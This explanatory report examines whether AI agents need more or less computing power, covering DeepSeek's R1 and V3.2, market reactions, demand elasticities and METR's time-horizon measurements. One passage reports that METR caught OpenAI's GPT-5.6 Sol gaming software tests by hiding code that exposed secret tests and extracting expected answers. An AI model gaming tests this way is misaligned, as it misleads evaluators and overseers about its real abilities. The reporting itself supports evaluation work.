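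DeepSeek obtained R1's 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold called Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing a repair and testing it. In Anthropic's terms, this is a workflow rather than an agent. The score measures how well R1 carried out the steps, but it doesn't show whether the model could choose them itself or recover when the sequence didn't suit the problem.

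Guo and colleagues expected to fix the problem with tool use in the next version, since they thought a training environment for it would not be hard to build, and DeepSeek later trained models for agent work. Reinforcement learning for software engineering was slower because checking an attempted repair takes a long time, so DeepSeek had not applied it on a large scale. The researchers proposed checking some attempts while the model worked on others, or fine-tuning on successful repairs.

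The same difficulty applies to other agent tasks. Software can check a mathematical answer almost instantly, but an agent may need many rounds, each with a wait for a tool, before it produces a result to check. For tasks such as writing, there may be no reliable automatic check. DeepSeek's $294,000 paid for training in which each attempt was a single answer and checking was mostly quick and reliable, so similar training for an agent would probably cost much more.

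## 2025: the dispute over whether agents would now need less computing power

On Monday, January 27, 2025, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train and run AI models, lost about 17% of its stock market value. DeepSeek had released its R1 model a week earlier, and investors feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer of them. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) and StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption* give slightly different totals, but either was the largest one-day loss for any company in US history and more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set in September 2024.

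Oracle's shares fell by roughly 15%, Nusca (2025) reported in *DeepSeek*, a Fortune newsletter. Days earlier, Oracle, OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centers in the United States over the next few years. That sum would pay for V3's final training run almost 90,000 times. Data centers also run experiments and serve customers, so the comparison is unfair, but it helps explain why people began to ask what the money was for.

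The AI industry had assumed that the company with the most Nvidia chips would have the best models. Sullivan wrote in *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI’s trillion-dollar assumption* that DeepSeek had put that assumption in doubt. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Sullivan that the industry's investment rested on scaling laws, which he called theoretical. If they held, whoever controlled the infrastructure would control much of the market.

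OpenAI's leaders still believed they needed more compute. Altman, who had said the year before that he needed to raise $7 trillion for data centers, now wrote that compute was more important than ever. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, noted that developers need compute for the experiments that lead to more efficient methods, as well as for the final training run. DeepSeek's trials of its methods for V3 support his point.

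R1 could not settle the dispute. It showed that a developer could match o1 with less compute than most people expected, but not how good a model the same methods would produce with much more compute.

### Three questions about compute

Asking whether agents will need less compute can mean at least three things, and people often gave the answer to one as if it were the answer to another:

1. **How much compute does it take to build and run an agent of a given ability?** An example is an agent that can reliably repair the login page. More efficient methods reduce this amount almost by definition.
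2. **How much compute does it take to build the best agent of its time?** This depends on how much better an agent becomes with more compute, and on how much developers can afford.
3. **How much compute do all agents use together?** This depends on how many tasks people give them, as well as on the compute for each task.

If a new method cut the compute needed to train and run a given agent to a tenth, a leading developer might keep its training budget the same and build a better agent. If customers then gave agents 20 times as many tasks, each using a tenth of the compute, running them all would take twice as much compute as before. DeepSeek's results were good evidence about the cost of a given model, but Nvidia's sales depend much more on what the leading developers spend and how much people use their models.

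### Models as a commodity

Several executives interviewed for CNBC's *How DeepSeek and next-generation AI agents could erode value of language models* (2025) expected language models to become a commodity, available from many suppliers at about the same quality. Thomas Wolf, who co-founded the model-sharing website Hugging Face, thought many models would be free. He compared them to websites, which were once a business in themselves and later became something companies such as Airbnb built on. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, wanted attention to shift from models to systems that combine them with a company's own data. Matt Calkins, who runs the software firm Appian, warned that too little difference between models would be bad for "high-spending first-movers".

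This could reduce spending on training, because a developer whose new model competitors can match within months may not be able to charge enough to recover the cost of a very large training run. All three executives had reason to hope for this outcome. Hugging Face depends on freely available models, Mistral competes with much richer developers, and Appian sells software rather than models.

The argument is mainly about who will make money, not how much computing power agents will need. Electricity is a commodity too, and the world uses a great deal of it. Models were also less interchangeable in early 2025 than the executives implied, at least for agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than R1 at software repair and far worse at mathematics. CNBC reported that Anthropic planned to build its own agent that year, a "virtual collaborator" that would write and test code and talk to coworkers.

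### Cheaper models and more people building agents

Harry McCracken, writing in Fast Company Middle East, expected DeepSeek's efficiency to help agents by making the technology accessible to more people with good ideas. *Agents of Change*, a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University policy brief by Krejsa and von Davier, similarly described the cost of inference as a serious bottleneck for agents, because only the largest companies could afford to run many of them. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly cost a tenth as much to run as comparable OpenAI models.

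They also wrote that DeepSeek's model could run on a personal computer with little loss in performance, which was too optimistic. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter it needs about 671 gigabytes of memory. A personal computer can run only the smaller, less capable models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

Krejsa and von Davier expected developers to use some of the savings to put more agents on each task. They cited one experiment in which agents checked one another's answers for unsupported claims, and another in which fact-checking agents produced 73% fewer false statements than GPT-4o alone. If the price of running an agent falls to a tenth, an agent with three checkers costs 40% of what the single agent used to cost. The customer pays less and gets a more reliable answer, but the checkers use up a third of the possible saving.

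Their brief therefore supports the view that agents will become cheaper, but it does not predict that agents will use less compute in total. They accept that energy use could rise substantially if hundreds of millions of phones ran their own models, because phones would run them less efficiently than data centers. Their first recommendation to policymakers is to supply more electricity.

### Small models for routine steps

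Researchers at Nvidia proposed a different way to save compute in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper with no new experiments. They defined a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user's agent. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" argues that an agent uses only a narrow part of a large model's abilities. Many of its steps are repetitive, such as summarizing a certain kind of document or writing a tool call in a fixed format. A company could record how its agent handles these steps, group similar ones together, and fine-tune a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. A large model would still handle open-ended reasoning and conversation. One small model the paper cites, Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, has 8 billion parameters and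 did better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools.

The researchers estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 billion to 175 billion parameters. The 2-FLOP rule gives a similar range, 10 to 25 times. But DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, about five times as many as the small model. Mixture of experts has thus made large models cheaper to run, which weakens the case for small ones.

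The saving for a whole agent also depends on how much of the work the small models take over. If they take a share s of it, and cost k times less to run than the large model, then:

**Cost compared with using only the large model = (1 − s) + s / k**

If small models do 80% of an agent's work at a tenth of the large model's cost, the agent costs 28% as much as it would with the large model alone, a reduction by a factor of 3.6. If the small models then became three times cheaper, that factor would rise only to 4.4. Even if they were free, it could not exceed five, because the large model would still do a fifth of the work.

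Small models may also make more mistakes. Suppose, using invented success rates, that a large model completes each step correctly 99.5% of the time. If nothing corrects its errors, it finishes a 100-step task 61% of the time. If a small model with a 98.5% success rate takes over 80 of those steps, that falls to 27%. Each attempt is still 3.6 times cheaper, but each completed task is only about 1.6 times cheaper. The Nvidia researchers expect fine-tuning and extra reasoning to make small models reliable enough for their narrow tasks.

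They are less certain about the economics. A data center can keep a general-purpose model busy with requests from many customers, while a specialized model may often sit idle. If a small model is ten times cheaper on fully used chips, but its chips are busy only a tenth as often as the large model's, the saving disappears. The researchers call this a valid objection and consider the question unsettled. Switching between models also makes caching less useful, because one model cannot use the keys and values that another has stored. A small model that takes over partway through a task has to process the earlier context itself or work from a short extract.

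### The Jevons paradox and the price of AI

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, quickly responded to the fear of falling demand by writing that as AI became more efficient and accessible, "we will see its use skyrocket". He was appealing to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Economists call it a rebound effect when efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it as a result. The Jevons paradox is the extreme case, in which the rebound is large enough to raise total consumption.

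Nusca's newsletter explained that this could happen with AI because the cost of running models had kept many large organizations from using them widely, and cheaper models would make many more uses worthwhile. Nvidia might lose some of this business to AMD, Google and others, since its advantage was smaller in chips for running models than in chips for training them. But a smaller share of a much larger market could still bring in more revenue. Nadella also had a commercial interest in the prediction, because Microsoft rents out computing power.

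Epoch AI also expected spending on compute to rise, but criticized the analogy with coal. Most energy studies find that the extra use prompted by greater efficiency is too small to increase total consumption. Greater efficiency has often increased water use, while more economical cars have generally saved money without increasing total fuel use. The history of coal therefore can't show what will happen with AI, which depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices.

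Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 0.5, a 1% fall in price increases the amount people buy by about 0.5%. When e stays the same at every price:

**Total spending ∝ price^(1 − e)**

A lower price reduces total spending if e is below 1 and increases it if e is above 1. The table shows what happens when the price of an agent's work falls tenfold.

| Price elasticity (e) | Number of tasks | Total spending | Total compute if each task needs a tenth as much | Total compute if each FLOP costs a tenth as much |
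|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises 3.2 times | Falls 3.2 times | Falls 3.2 times | Rises 3.2 times |
| 1 | Rises 10 times | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises 10 times |
| 1.5 | Rises 32 times | Rises 3.2 times | Rises 3.2 times | Rises 32 times |

The last two columns differ because a price can fall for different reasons. If a model becomes more efficient, each task needs less compute, so total compute rises only if e is above 1. If chips get cheaper or an AI company accepts a lower profit, each task needs as much compute as before, so any increase in tasks raises the total. Part of the price gap between o1 and R1 probably came from OpenAI's profit margin.

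Bruegel expected the increase in use to outweigh the fall in price, which implies that e is above 1, but neither Bruegel nor Nadella estimated e. Both sides were largely guessing in early 2025, though later spending provides some evidence.

The elasticity will also probably change as prices fall. Suppose a person charges $20 for a job. Cutting an agent's price from $200 to $100 would attract almost nobody, but cutting it from $30 to $10 might attract most customers. A cut to $1 might then make little difference, because agents would already be doing nearly all of these jobs.

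All of this assumes that the agent can do the work. OpenAI's Operator ordered groceries so badly that few people would have used it for that even if it had been free. Demand for agents at the time probably depended more on reliability than on price.

### Whether agents can replace labor

Epoch AI based its own argument on a different measure, the elasticity of substitution, σ. This describes how readily buyers replace other things, such as human labor, with AI when AI becomes cheaper relative to them:

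**Spending on AI / spending on everything else ∝ (relative price of AI)^(1 − σ)**

A tenfold fall in the relative price of AI multiplies this ratio by 3.2 if σ is 1.5 and divides it by 3.2 if σ is 0.5. The formula looks like the one for price elasticity, but it describes how buyers divide their money, not how much they spend on AI in total. A growing company could spend a smaller share of its budget on AI and still spend more dollars on it.

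The two measures are linked. If the total budget is fixed and AI takes up a share s of it:

**e = σ − s × (σ − 1)**

When AI is a tiny part of the budget, σ and e are almost equal. If AI takes up half the budget and σ is 1.5, e is 1.25. Confusing them therefore matters mainly in forecasts where AI takes over much of the economy.

Agents' abilities directly affect σ. A coding agent that works without supervision can replace hours of a programmer's time, so a company has reason to move money from wages to compute as agents become cheaper. If every agent needs a programmer to watch it, cheaper compute can't replace much labor. Epoch AI calls the shift towards cheaper AI the substitution effect. This effect depends on agents being able to work independently, which early agents could not do.

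Cheaper computing does not always raise the share of the economy spent on computers. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000, and then its share declined. Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated, much as a person with one good phone gains little from a second. The market for chatbots could become saturated in the same way once everyone has a good one.

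Epoch AI thinks agents could avoid this because the market for labor is so large. Workers in the United States receive about 60% of national income, while computing hardware accounts for about 0.6%. If AI could do all human work, and businesses spent as much on compute as they now spend on wages, hardware's share would rise 100-fold. That figure is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast, because businesses would pay that much only if AI labor stayed scarce, and competition between AI companies could push its price far below a human wage.

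### Why the data centers needed agents

In *A generational infrastructure buildout might hinge on AI agents* (April 2025), Long, who worked at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, examined whether chatbots alone could pay for the new data centers. If people sent chatbots 5 trillion queries a year, as many as they type into Google, the queries would bring in roughly $27 billion at about half a cent each. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta expected to invest a combined $315 billion in 2025, much of it in AI. Long also thought that the cost of running models could fall another 1,000-fold over ten years, so that the compute for all those queries would cost well under $1 billion a year.

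Half a cent per query doesn't follow from Long's stated assumptions. Long assumes about 4,870 input tokens and 1,460 output tokens per query, at GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 and $10 per million. That comes to 2.7 cents per query, or $134 billion a year. At those prices, chatbots could bring in the equivalent of one year's investment in less than three years. The conclusion that chat cannot justify the data centers therefore depends heavily on costs continuing to fall. If they fall 1,000-fold, the conclusion holds whether the starting figure is half a cent or 2.7 cents.

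Long argued that agents, reasoning models or other new uses would have to supply the missing demand, and imagined systems that use millions of times as much compute as a chatbot. That is far more than anyone had measured. Bai and colleagues later reported that coding agents used up to 3,500 times as many tokens as a single question, but caching made the difference in compute much smaller. A 1,000-fold fall in costs would cancel nearly all of even that increase, so people would also have to give agents an enormous number of tasks.

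### Jensen Huang's "100 times"

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to DeepSeek at the company's annual conference in March 2025 by saying that agents and reasoning required "easily 100 times more" computation than people had expected a year earlier, according to the transcript in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2025). He offered two ways to reach that number. A model might write 100 times as many tokens, or it might write ten times as many on chips that worked ten times faster, for a combined factor of 100, because users wouldn't wait ten times as long.

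The second calculation counts the same increase twice. Suppose a model used to write 1,000 tokens in 10 seconds and now has to write 10,000 in the same time. By the 2-FLOP rule, it needs ten times as many FLOP, so the chips have to do arithmetic ten times as fast to finish in 10 seconds. That extra speed is needed only because there is more arithmetic to do, so it doesn't add another factor of ten.

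Faster answers can still require more chips. A chip works most efficiently when it handles many users' requests together, but each user then waits longer. In Huang's example, one megawatt of Nvidia's older Hopper chips could produce about 2.5 million tokens per second if users were very patient. If each user received 100 tokens per second, the same chips produced about 100,000 in total, 25 times fewer. On older chips, writing ten times as many tokens at a much higher speed could plausibly require 100 times the capacity. An agent that works in the background for an hour may not need that speed.

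Huang also showed a demonstration in which two models had to seat wedding guests without putting feuding relatives together. An older model gave a wrong answer in 439 tokens, while R1 got it right using almost 9,000, about 20 times as many. Huang said that R1 also needed more computation because it was more complex, and mentioned its 680 billion parameters. But R1 uses only 37 billion of them for each token. If the older model was a dense model with 70 billion parameters, R1's answer took about ten times as many FLOP. This was a single example, which Nvidia chose.

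Later in the speech, Huang said that Nvidia's new Blackwell chips ran a reasoning model 40 times as well as Hopper chips with the same amount of electricity. That figure came from the company's own simulations. If both numbers were right, 100 times as much computation would need only 2.5 times as much electricity.

Huang had financial reasons to predict high demand. Goldman (2025) noted in *Nvidia’s race to win the Super Bowl of AI* that Nvidia would earn more if AI needed more computation, and that its chips could cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. Huang's fortune had fallen by $20.1 billion on January 27, according to Berger (2025). He never specified how much computation people had expected a year earlier, so nobody can test his claim directly.

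Huang's figure is reasonable for some agents and far too high for others. The 50-round agent in the earlier example uses 108 times as much compute as a short chat, even with caching, but that multiple depends on the number of rounds and the amount of new text, which vary widely between tasks. Huang's figure also applies to each task rather than to the total demand for chips.

### Whether developers would spend the savings on better models

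A developer that finds a cheaper way to train a model can use the saving to train a better one. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) gave a simplified example in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. If a new method halves the cost, the 60% model costs $50 million. Amodei expected developers to still spend $100 million and get a better model, because greater intelligence is so valuable. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

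His numbers can show when this makes sense. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. Suppose every point is worth the same amount, v, to the developer. At any level of spending, one more dollar then adds about 8.7v / spending dollars of value (20 divided by the natural logarithm of 10 is 8.7). It pays to keep spending until that falls to one dollar, which gives:

**Best training budget ≈ 8.7 × v**

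If each point is worth $10 million, the best budget is about $87 million. If a new method makes training two or ten times as efficient, the developer still spends that amount but gets a better model. For efficiency to increase the budget, as Amodei predicted, later points have to be worth more than earlier ones. If they are worth less, efficiency reduces the budget.

With agents, later gains may well be worth more, because an agent that makes errors less often can complete much longer tasks. An agent that can finish a day's work may be worth far more than ten that each fail after the first hour.

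Amodei also thought R1's low cost reflected unusual timing. Developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, so spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. He expected the leading companies to raise this spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which would end the temporary equality between companies.

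Amodei wrote in the essay that a model of V3's quality could cost eight times less than the leading US models of a year earlier and still be on the normal trend. Bruegel later attributed the eightfold figure to him, but he was not estimating how much DeepSeek had cut training costs. He was not neutral, since he was also arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Those limits matter more if the best models still need many chips in the future.

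The general idea was older than DeepSeek. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguished two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The performance effect lets a developer with a fixed budget reach a higher level. Smaller developers can therefore reach the level the leaders used to have, while the leaders use the same improvements to move further ahead.

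R1 made the access effect easy to see, because anyone could download a model about as good as o1. The performance effect was harder to see, since it would appear only when richer developers applied similar methods to larger training runs. In support of it, Epoch AI notes that spending on AI compute had grown more than 1,000-fold while training methods were rapidly becoming more efficient. This shows that spending can rise as efficiency improves, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth. The success of ChatGPT, for instance, also gave companies a reason to invest.

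Pilz and colleagues identify an exception for tasks with a ceiling, beyond which better performance is impossible or useless. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now brings almost no advantage. An agent that sorts customers' e-mails could reach a similar ceiling, and its developer might then use any further efficiency gains to save money. Competition can delay this point, because in fields such as trading and law even a slightly better model may win most of the business.

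OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to build agents that could work alone for days, and they were still far from that goal. As long as more training kept bringing them closer, they had little reason to respond to DeepSeek by spending less on training.

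## Mid-2025 to 2026: how much training the better agents took

Between early 2025 and the spring of 2026, the length of the software tasks that the best agents could complete grew about 16-fold or more. Larger pre-training runs seem to explain only part of this growth. Developers also put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt agent tasks. At first, this took little compute compared with pre-training.

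### METR's time horizons

The 16-fold figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time.

METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent several times on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

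**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The agent usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

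| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

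The dates are release dates, except for Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May. The first four values come from METR (2026), which released a larger set of tasks that January. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent values by up to about a quarter, so growth during 2025 was probably a little slower than the table suggests. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024.

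*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the gains mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, two areas where the first agents had failed.

### Why the highest values are uncertain

A test can measure an agent's limit only if it includes tasks the agent fails. METR's January set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks in the set would take a person 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

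The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how imprecise the tests were by early 2026. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration that winter might have been a statistical artifact.

Cheating caused a different problem that June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests, and in another the model extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. It estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating attempts, but trusted neither figure. METR still believed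 the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication.

The spacing of the time-horizon scale is also misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks with 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive, but it supports the later gains, which mostly fall where difficulty rises steadily.

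In November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

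### Slower progress on everyday research

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that software can check, unlike most ordinary work. For comparison, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how agents did on the company's own research. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

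Fitting METR's formula to these figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. On these estimates, the horizon doubled roughly every five months but in October was still far below the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The estimates are rough because the fit uses only two points for each month and both horizons lie at or below the bottom of the measured range.

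In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The same rough fit supports his argument, with an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The rise was small because most of the improvement came on tasks that agents still failed more often than not. An agent with a 46% success rate can save a researcher a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot, but few people would leave it to work alone.

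Agents did improve, since METR's and OpenAI's scores both rose substantially. METR's scores are best read as measures of well-specified software work, and most of the evidence linking agents to training compute is also about that kind of work.

### GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-4.5 was the company's largest pre-trained model at the time and did not reason at length before answering. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 38% for GPT-4.5 and 74.9% for GPT-5. Yet Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute in total. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for either model, so Epoch AI inferred this from public evidence.

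Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI could gain more by using compute for reinforcement learning than for another very large pre-training run. This was attractive because, if reinforcement learning makes up 1% of a model's training compute, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Amodei had made a similar point about R1.

That advantage can't last, because once reinforcement learning makes up half of all training compute, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-5 to be an exception and later models to use more compute again.

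Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reached a similar conclusion about the whole industry in 2025. They wrote that the year's gains in mathematics, science and other fields where answers are easy to check had come "largely without the need for larger training runs". They also noted that the time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August.

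These findings are evidence against the view, common in 2024, that better agents would need ever larger pre-training runs. They are weaker evidence about how much computing power a developer needs in total, because developers also use it to run experiments, generate training data and serve customers.

### Why reinforcement learning for agents is expensive

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, which has a model attempt each problem many times and compares the scores. The same method works for agents, but each attempt costs much more. A rough formula for the model's share of the cost is:

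**RL FLOP ≈ tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × 8 × active parameters**

The 8 in the formula is the sum of 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it. The formula assumes that caching works and leaves out the extra compute that attention needs in a long context. If an R1-style answer takes 10,000 tokens and an agent's attempt takes 100,000, training the agent takes ten times as much compute for the same number of attempts.

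Each attempt also needs its own environment. To practice software repairs 16 times, the agent needs 16 separate copies of the program, each with the tools installed and the tests ready to run. The developer has to build these environments, keep the model from cheating in them, and pay for ordinary computers to run them.

After all this, the model may learn only whether it succeeded. This was the philosopher Toby Ord's main criticism in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model in pre-training learns from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens, or even millions, before it gets a single "right" or "wrong". Ord estimated that this cuts the information a model can gain per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

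The loss is even greater on very hard tasks. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt carries on average this much information, in bits:

**Information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)**

That is one bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when p is 10% and 0.08 bits when p is 1%. An agent therefore uses the most tokens and learns the least per attempt when a task is long and it nearly always fails. Cotra had raised a similar concern in her 2020 report, which made training compute proportional to the length of each trial.

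R1-Zero shows why the number of bits in training feedback can be a poor guide to how much a model improves. Verdicts on its roughly 5.3 million attempts could have provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, yet its AIME score rose fivefold. If pre-training had already given the model most of the ability, as Guo and colleagues thought, a little well-targeted information was enough to bring it out. Ord's argument is stronger as a warning about the future, since tasks that take days will require longer attempts and may require abilities that pre-training did not supply.

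Developers can also give partial credit. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on TravelPlanner, where an agent has to find flights, hotels and restaurants and write an itinerary that meets every requirement. Rewarding a model with 7 billion parameters for each requirement met, rather than only for a perfect plan, raised its final success rate from 60.9% to 62.8%. The gain was small, probably because the model had already learned from examples and got some plans right from the start. Partial credit would presumably matter more on a task that the model almost never completed.

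### How DeepSeek trained V3.2 for agent work

R1 couldn't use tools, and DeepSeek had promised to fix that. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published that December, gives an unusually detailed account of how a developer trains a model for agent work. The company assembled about 85,000 tasks of four kinds:

| Kind of agent | Tasks | Environment | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real search tools | Written by AI agents |
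| Software repair | 24,667 | Real programs | Fault reports on GitHub |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real coding software | Existing problems |
| General | 4,417 | 1,827 artificial environments | Written by an AI agent |

To create software repair tasks, DeepSeek searched millions of bug reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for those with a known fix and a test. An AI agent then installed each program and the software it needed. DeepSeek kept a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail.

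For the general tasks, an agent built the whole environment:

1. Starting from a category such as travel planning, it collected data from the internet and stored them in a database.
2. It wrote a set of tools for looking up that data, such as one that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It wrote a simple task, a program that solves the task using only those tools, and another program that checks the solution.
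4. It made the task harder step by step, updating both programs and adding tools when necessary.

In one example task, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The limits on meals and tickets for the second day depend on the price of that day's hotel. Finding such a plan takes a lot of searching, but a short program can check it quickly. DeepSeek discarded tasks that its model failed in all 100 attempts, because the model would have learned nothing from them.

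The artificial tasks were difficult even for the best models. On a sample of 50, GPT-5 solved 62% on its first attempt and an earlier version of DeepSeek's model solved 12%. Training on these tasks alone improved results on three tests of tool use in environments the model had not seen. Training only on search and code did not, which suggests that an agent needs practice on a wide range of tasks.

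### V3.2's results and its training budget

DeepSeek ran V3.2 on several agent tests. MCP-Mark and Tool-Decathlon, which the table includes, give agents a variety of everyday software tools.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 73.1% | 74.9% | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 46.4% | 35.2% | 42.8% | 54.2% |
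| BrowseComp (web search) | 51.4% | 54.9% | 24.1% | No score |
| MCP-Mark (software tools) | 38.0% | 50.9% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Tool-Decathlon (software tools) | 35.2% | 29.0% | 38.6% | 36.4% |

R1 had scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified 11 months earlier, in a fixed workflow. V3.2 scored one and a half times as high with a base model of the same family and size. The comparison with other companies' models is less certain, because DeepSeek chose the tests and used its own scaffold for some of them.

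More inference compute helped too. Over 20% of the BrowseComp questions needed more than the model's 128,000-token context. The scaffold let the agent keep searching by deleting the record of earlier tool calls whenever the context was nearly full, which raised its score from 51.4% to 67.6%.

DeepSeek reports that V3.2's post-training, meaning everything after pre-training, used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training. For the original V3, post-training took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%. R1's training used 5.5% as much compute as V3's pre-training. If the 10% also refers to V3's pre-training, V3.2's post-training took at least 266,000 chip-hours, about 53 times as many as V3's. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $530,000.

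A hypothetical example shows how agent training can reach that level. Suppose a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters made 16 attempts at each of the 85,000 tasks, and each attempt took 100,000 tokens. By the formula for reinforcement learning, this would need about 4 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.2% of the compute for V3's pre-training. If the chips worked at a tenth of their pre-training speed, as they seem to have done for R1-Zero, the training would use about 12% as many chip-hours as V3's pre-training.

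V3.2 also needs less computation for long attempts than V3 would. V3 relates each new token to every earlier one. In V3.2, a small, fast component scores the earlier tokens, and the rest of the model relates the new token only to the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. In a context of 108,000 tokens, this cuts the main calculation about 53-fold.

### What DeepSeek says it lacked

*DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world, compared with the best closed models, to "fewer total training FLOPs". DeepSeek plans to fix this with more pre-training. The paper also lists too little post-training compute among the reasons why open models in general do poorly on hard tasks. DeepSeek saw steady gains as it increased its reinforcement learning budget and expected more.

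This is the developer's own diagnosis, not the result of an experiment that isolated the effect of compute. It still matters because the same company's earlier models led investors to expect that AI would need fewer chips.

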